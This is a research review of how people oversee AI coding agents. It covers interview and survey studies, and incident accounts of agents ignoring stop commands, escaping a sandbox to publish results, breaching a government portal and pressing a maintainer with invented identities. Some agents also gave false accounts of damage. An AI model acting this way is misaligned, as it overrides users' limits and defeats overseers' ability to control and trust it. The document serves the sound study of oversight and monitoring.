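Dhanorkar and colleagues held their 17 interviews in July and August 2025. They recruited twelve of the developers from their own company, Microsoft, because confidentiality agreements made people elsewhere reluctant to talk. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day.

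The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who did mostly glanced at it. One reason is probably that the tasks they gave agents on production software were usually small and well defined, taking between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Runs of 15 to 25 minutes occurred mainly in prototype work or among the heaviest users.

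They relied on signs of trouble instead of watching the agent. Those signs included an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One developer said that after half an hour or more an agent starts doing things nobody asked for. These signs reveal a struggling agent, so they wouldn't have helped in the clinic's first session, where the agent finished promptly and every test passed.

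Two of the developers also found corrections during a run unreliable, which leaves less to gain from spotting a problem early.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers. It concludes that professionals don't "vibe code", meaning that they don't simply trust the AI and skip careful review. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because a developer can keep control through the plan and the review without watching the run.

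### Four shortcuts in reviewing finished work

The developers in the Microsoft study talked most about reviewing work after a run. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts the developers used. The researchers at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or just a way of coping, but settled on calling them imperfect but necessary.

One developer treated the plan as a record of the work, reading it and looking at the result without caring what the agent did in between. This is much quicker than reading code, and it works as long as the agent carries out the plan correctly. In the clinic's first session, the plan was sound but one line of code was wrong.

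Several developers found test results easier to review than code. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people checked the tests thoroughly enough. But passing tests don't prove that the code is correct, because the tests can miss the same case as the code, as they did in the clinic's first session. This is especially likely when the agent writes both.

Developers skimmed function names, summaries of changes and the agent's stated reasons, looking for anything out of place. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it will usually miss a wrong number in an ordinary-looking line.

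One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line and it all looked fine to them. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. People rely on this shortcut when they are least able to recognise a mistake, and two agents can easily make the same one, particularly if the request is misleading. A colleague who knows the language would give a better second opinion.

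The developers relied on shortcuts more when less was at stake. One read and approved every line of production code, because colleagues might ask in a meeting exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The study didn't measure how often developers missed mistakes when using each shortcut.

### Why people approve requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners answer permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, half of them in Sweden and most at large companies, and then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared. The 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, received the questions about permissions.

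| What respondents said | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More willing to allow read-only access | 98% |
| More willing when the agent works in an isolated environment | 82% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 77% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never grant administrator access | 56% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 48% |
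| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Approve by default | 21% |

People approved requests when they were limited in scope, carried little risk and fitted the task. They also approved requests because there were too many prompts to read, the prompts looked familiar, or a deadline was close. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

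Approvals that someone thought about look the same in a log as approvals given without thought. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers that software designed to learn what to allow should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. The same caution applies to a colleague who joins a shared session and sees forty approvals in a row, because perhaps nobody thought about most of them.

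The things people would never allow are easier to act on, because a team can agree on its own list and write deny rules for it.

### Overreach within the permitted limits

Some interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user wanted. One asked an agent with access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others too. Another said an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and rewrote the README. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should separate what an agent may do from what the user meant it to do.

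After a third interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on working. Agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, which is often useful, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limit they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Until tools offer this, people can state the wider limit when they refuse. For example, "don't change the live database by any means" would stop the clinic's agent from writing another script to do so, which "don't run this script" leaves it free to do.

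Misunderstandings like these seem to be a more common reason for stepping in than dangerous commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51% because it had changed more than they requested, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may be rarer, but a prompt that shows one command at a time makes it hard to notice that the whole task has drifted.

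### Testing agents in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory for the research institute Data & Society. Biologists and computer scientists there were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could carry out routine analyses in a way scientists would accept. Passi also co-wrote the Microsoft study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

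They sort oversight into three practices. Two of these, post-hoc auditing and real-time monitoring, correspond to what the Microsoft study calls reviewing afterwards and monitoring during the run. The third, which they call "steering", means shaping the task before the agent starts, by setting limits, revising the plan or supplying context. Most product documentation instead uses "steering" to mean sending messages to an agent that is already working.

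In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The right method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. With other flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer. The team found the problem only when it examined how the agent had reached the result.

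Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. Passi and Singh recommend that toolmakers display a few informative cues like this one, rather than everything the agent does. That would suit a live session, where observers have only seconds to react.

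Even a good cue doesn't reveal every error, though. The researcher also said that when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks reasonable.

The laboratory team examined the results only after running its tests, so the fieldwork doesn't show whether anyone would spot these cues in time to stop an agent. The team was also looking for faults as part of its job, unlike most people who use agents.

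### Oversight as shared work

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight has four components, and the fourth depends on the other three.

| Component | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | To understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail |
| Observation | To see its steps and assumptions as well as its output |
| Control | To limit its tools and data, and forbid some courses of action |
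| Intervention | To pause, redirect or undo its work in time |

They argue that companies tend to supply the fourth component, and sometimes the third, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling over 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A pause button is little help if the user has to read all of those messages to know when to press it.

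Passi and Singh therefore argue that responsibility for failures should be shared. The companies that build agents decide what users can see and which controls they have, and the organisations that adopt agents decide how much time, training and authority their staff get. If the user alone answers for failures, the blame falls on somebody who may have had no real chance of preventing them. They call this person a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish.

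They want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. Organisations should decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun, and treat this as part of those people's jobs. Teams should agree on how to review work and raise concerns.

When everyone shares responsibility, no one may feel responsible, as research on social loafing suggests. Naming the person who can halt the agent partly addresses this problem. A sensible approach for a shared session is for the organisation to provide the time and tools while one named person still decides on each important change.

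The fieldwork supports the claim that checking an agent's method is hard. The recommendations for organisations rest more on argument, since the cases come from one laboratory that was evaluating agents. These recommendations also concern responsibility shared between companies, employers and users. The fieldwork didn't examine whether two colleagues watching one session catch more problems than one would.

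### Teams that share one agent

No published study appears to have followed a work team as it supervised a shared coding session. Bringing in a colleague may still be uncommon. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% relied on another developer when reviewing an agent's code.

The closest study, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), examined an agent for office coordination. Google, the researchers' employer, had placed the agent in the group chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams. It filed bugs, scheduled meetings and summarised discussions, often without anyone asking. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, choosing some who liked the agent and some who didn't.

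The agent's mistakes were easy to spot because more people saw them than would have in a private session. They also interrupted more people. The agent once covered documents with comments about supposed errors, many of which were differences between an older draft and a newer one. The next morning, developers lost working time going through a pile of notifications. The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.

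It was less clear who was in charge of the agent. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. When an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking, it messaged the lead privately to ask for such feedback in private. This impressed some people, but the rest of the team can't learn from private corrections, so teams that share an agent would do better to keep corrections in the channel.

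Participants also moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places the agent couldn't see. This protected the information, but an agent and any colleagues who follow only the shared channel will lack some of the context.

Other studies of shared AI have involved writers and learners. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), teams treated agents and their tasks as shared once someone had created them, although some participants wanted owners to control access. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) reports that when two people learned to program with one shared AI, they were less likely to rely on it uncritically. One participant found it helpful that both partners saw the same output, because otherwise one might refer to something the other couldn't see. This modestly supports sharing the session itself instead of describing it to colleagues,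 but learners may behave quite differently from a team with a deadline.

Colleagues may also disagree about how much freedom an agent should have. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of activity, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2%. The rest was unexplained. A team would be wise to agree on how much freedom to give an agent before a session starts.

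### Whether light supervision is enough

The developers who rarely watched their agents had good reasons. Suppose an agent does 100 one-minute jobs, 20 of them go wrong, and reviewing a finished job takes ten minutes. Watching every run takes 100 minutes. Noticing 30% of the bad runs would save six reviews, or 60 minutes, so watching would take 40 minutes more than it saved. Small jobs are also easy to redo, tests catch some errors without anyone watching, and a reviewer at the end can read the whole change at their own pace.

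This case depends on somebody reviewing the work properly later, and all four shortcuts reduce that review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. A developer who neither watches the agent nor reviews its code relies entirely on tests. One of Salerno's interviewees described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code, and shipping it once it worked in a test.

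Some harm also can't be found by reviewing the code. An agent that reads a password file or deletes a patient's consent form may leave the program looking perfect. The fruit fly test shows that a correct answer can come from a method that will fail next time.

Light supervision seems right for small jobs that are easy to undo, provided that someone other than the agent has thought about the tests. The calculation above doesn't apply to work on live data, because it leaves out harm that a late review can't undo. For jobs in between, the right amount of supervision depends mainly on size. A team that keeps each job small enough to review properly can watch very little, which is roughly what the Microsoft interviewees were trying to do.

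### What expert users can tell us

Interviews are a good way to learn about reasons and habits that logs don't record. A single account is enough to show that a problem exists, such as an agent that carries on after several refusals. Salerno and colleagues stopped interviewing when the last two people raised no new themes. This suggests that the interviews covered the range of views among people like the participants, but it doesn't show how common each view is.

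People are less reliable when they report how carefully they review an agent's work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permission requests, but only 48% said they read them carefully. Experiments have found that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they missed something, and reviewers can't report mistakes they never noticed. Long and colleagues got closer to actual practice by asking developers to share their screens and walk through a real project, though the developers could choose which project to show.

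Expert users may also be better or worse at overseeing agents than other users. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder, which is plausible. But newer users of Claude Code approved more actions one at a time, so they may watch more closely while understanding less.

The tools have changed since the Microsoft interviews, when developers mostly gave agents one-minute jobs. By 2026, the developers Long and colleagues interviewed commonly ran three sessions at once, and Claude Code had begun to answer most permission prompts itself. Short jobs can't explain why developers don't watch an agent that runs for an hour, though running several agents at once makes each one harder to follow.

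The 2026 surveys don't establish whether people watch agents more than they did in 2025. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. Salerno and colleagues found that 69% interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while they worked, and that 40% let them run with little monitoring. Those two shares add up to 109%, so at least ten of the 107 respondents did both, presumably on different tasks. Neither survey measured how often respondents did these things, and neither repeated the 2025 interviews' questions with the same kind of people.

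## Incidents in which people did or did not step in

Reports of specific failures can show details such as what someone saw and whether they could stop the agent in time, which interviews about habits seldom do. Some agent developers have published accounts of their own incidents, and many users have posted complaints after losing files.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where users report faults for developers to fix. Confirmed harm had occurred in 158 reports, and the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive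 action.

User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the action was approved automatically, so nobody reviewed it. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving. About six reports involved both problems. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Reading the uninformative prompts more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because they showed a command without showing which files it would change. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and a person would have to open the script to find out what that is.

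The counts don't show that automatic approval is riskier. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the share of interactive Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks bypassed, so sessions with automatic approval aren't obviously over-represented. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and some of their writers probably didn't mention their settings.

For the 207 reports of harm or a demonstrated attack, the researchers also recorded when the user noticed and whether the user could recover. Each half of the table leaves out reports that lacked the information for that half.

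| When the user noticed | Share | Recovery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 83% | Easy | 31% |
| Later | 10% | Took substantial effort | 29% |
| Never | 8% | Partly or wholly impossible | 40% |

Many people evidently noticed the loss immediately but couldn't reverse it. The agent rarely warned them. Where the reports described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%.

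Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see what their commands had changed undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to accept or reject. A late reviewer can therefore still prevent damage to files, but only if they notice it. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

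### A researcher who couldn't stop her agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, set an OpenClaw agent to work on her crowded email inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages. According to PC Gamer, she watched it do this and couldn't stop it from her phone. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* summarises a TechCrunch report that the agent ignored her repeated commands to stop, and that she posted screenshots of them. She had to run to the computer where the agent was working.

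Yue noticed the mistake and acted on it immediately, so only the last condition for a live catch was not met. A typed "stop" is only a steering message. A colleague sitting at that computer could probably have ended the run in seconds.

Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. She believes that her real inbox, which was much larger, made the software condense the conversation and lose her instruction. The trial was too small to expose this problem. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of instructions being lost from an agent's conversation in this way.

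The evidence is one person's account and her screenshots, though she had little reason to invent an embarrassing story. She called it a "rookie mistake". Speakers discussed the case at a large technology conference in Barcelona in March, but Ahmed doesn't mention any change to OpenClaw. A team that watches agents from phones could still learn from the case and test, on harmless data, whether the stop control works on every device people will use.

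### A model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI was able to stop one of its own agents, but only after the agent had published results outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group inside the company was using. During an evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only to the company's Slack, but it submitted them on GitHub, following the public benchmark's process for submitting results.

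The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model got past it in about an hour, which would have given an attentive observer time to step in. OpenAI describes the internal use as monitored, but doesn't say whether anyone was following this session or who first noticed the post. Staff closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

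OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents. In another session, each of the model's steps could look acceptable on its own, but together they worked towards something nobody would have approved. The company therefore added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines it and decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier to inspect, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built new tests from the incidents.

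Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't give numbers, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in every replay. The severity judgments are also debatable. One missed command would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on a machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

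The new monitor leaves the final decision to the user, but participants in Yan's study approved nearly half of the out-of-scope actions that a model referred to them. A rare pause that concerns a whole session may get more attention than a prompt about one task, provided the monitor is seldom wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its first version was deliberately conservative, and it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since. By July, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access returned.

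### A breach found in old logs

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal. The portal holds statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. OpenAI was evaluating the agent's unreleased model at the time. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

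| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reached the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach while reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness | 88 |

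Either organisation could presumably have cut the agent off if anyone there had known what it was doing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Live monitoring could have removed most of the first 54 days. The next 29 were due to a failure to pass on what OpenAI's staff already knew, which no display or alarm would have fixed. Teams that share sessions could have the same problem on a smaller scale if an observer sees something wrong and doesn't know whom to tell.

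OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company will now notify those affected immediately, even with partial information, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he credited this with letting the company warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is far faster than 83 days, but the alarm evidently didn't prevent that breach.

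### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI found the Australian breach because it was searching its records after a more serious incident. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

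There had been earlier signs in training runs that began in May and June, when agents started using a shared message board although OpenAI meant most of its agents to stay isolated from one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the delay, and OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Such signals are easier to pick out from thousands of ordinary runs in hindsight. Still, the case suggests that a record of odd behaviour is of little use unless somebody has the job of acting on it.

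OpenAI responded with tighter isolation and wider monitoring of its agents' reasoning and tool use. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* describes a multi-stage system that checks the model's output as the model produces it and escalates anything worrying. This makes sense when there are too many runs for people to read. Somebody must still respond to what the system escalates, and OpenAI has not published how many real problems its monitor finds for each false alarm.

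### A maintainer who refused the code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions, across ten runs, that agents took on the real internet and that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

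Nobody at AISI was watching the agents as they worked. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI could have stopped the agents at any time, but nobody knew there was a reason to. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

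The maintainer, by contrast, couldn't see the session or stop the agent, but the code needed their approval to enter the project, so they could block it by refusing. Maintainers also tend to read a stranger's code with some suspicion, whereas a developer answering a permission prompt is usually waiting for their own agent to finish. These differences may partly explain why the maintainer did better than most of Anthropic's testers. But this is a single case, and AISI warned that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

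The invented identities also matter for shared review because they made one agent's support look like several independent opinions. A team that requires a second approval should make sure it comes from a person the team knows.

AISI has since begun building monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during an evaluation. It is also adding finer controls on internet access, checking that each task has a legitimate solution, and auditing past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour. The test conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible but gives little idea of how often it would happen in an ordinary coding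 session.

### Three actions that Anthropic's check stopped

In its August announcement, Anthropic described three actions that its automated check had stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 *pods* (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
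- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

Each time, Claude found a safer way or asked the user. When the upload failed, for example, the check blocked the public site and the user decided what to do next. Nothing had left the company, so the user could take as long as they needed. OpenAI's staff had to deal with a similar mistake after the results were already on GitHub.

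None of these catches depended on a person noticing a problem, which is the main appeal of a check that can refuse an action. However, Anthropic chose the examples to support a product decision and gives only a sentence or two about each. Outsiders can't tell whether the user would have refused the action or whether another safeguard would have stopped it.

### Catches that nobody reports

Public cases make people look worse at catching mistakes than they are, because a caught mistake usually leaves nothing to report. If the support worker in the clinic's migration speaks up before the script runs, the developer fixes the script. If nobody speaks up, patients miss appointments and someone may well write about it.

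The size of this bias depends on how often each kind of event becomes public. If people catch a share c of dangerous actions, a is the chance that a catch becomes public, and b is the chance that a miss does, then

share of catches among public cases = c × a / (c × a + (1 − c) × b)

If people catch 900 of 1,000 dangerous actions, and 1% of the catches but half of the misses become public, readers will see 9 catches and 50 misses. The catch rate in the public record would be about 15%, although the true rate is 90%.

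The 290 reports of damaged files probably have this bias. In two fifths of those with a known outcome, the damage was at least partly permanent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* started from whole recorded sessions, and nearly all the damage it found was easy to reverse. People seldom file a complaint about a file they restored in a minute. The 83% share who noticed immediately is probably too high as well, since people who never notice a loss can't report it. Zhong and colleagues' cases of unaware users came from security researchers.

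Companies that sell safeguards have a reason to publicise catches, so their examples lean towards cases where the safeguard worked. Even so, they publish very few. According to Anthropic, Gusto found that the check in Claude Code's auto mode had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Some of those blocks will have been mistakes, and hardly any would appear in a public account.

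People may also step in without saying so. Fortune (2026) reported in September that AI agents had been posting pages on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site that outside researchers linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had noticed and shut the agents down. If they are right, the staff caught the problem, but the public learned of it only because outsiders investigated.

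Searching every session for a particular problem avoids some of this bias because it doesn't depend on complaints. OpenAI found the Australian breach this way. Anthropic told the same parliamentary inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. Such searches can still miss problems nobody thought to look for, and so far the companies have mostly searched their own records.
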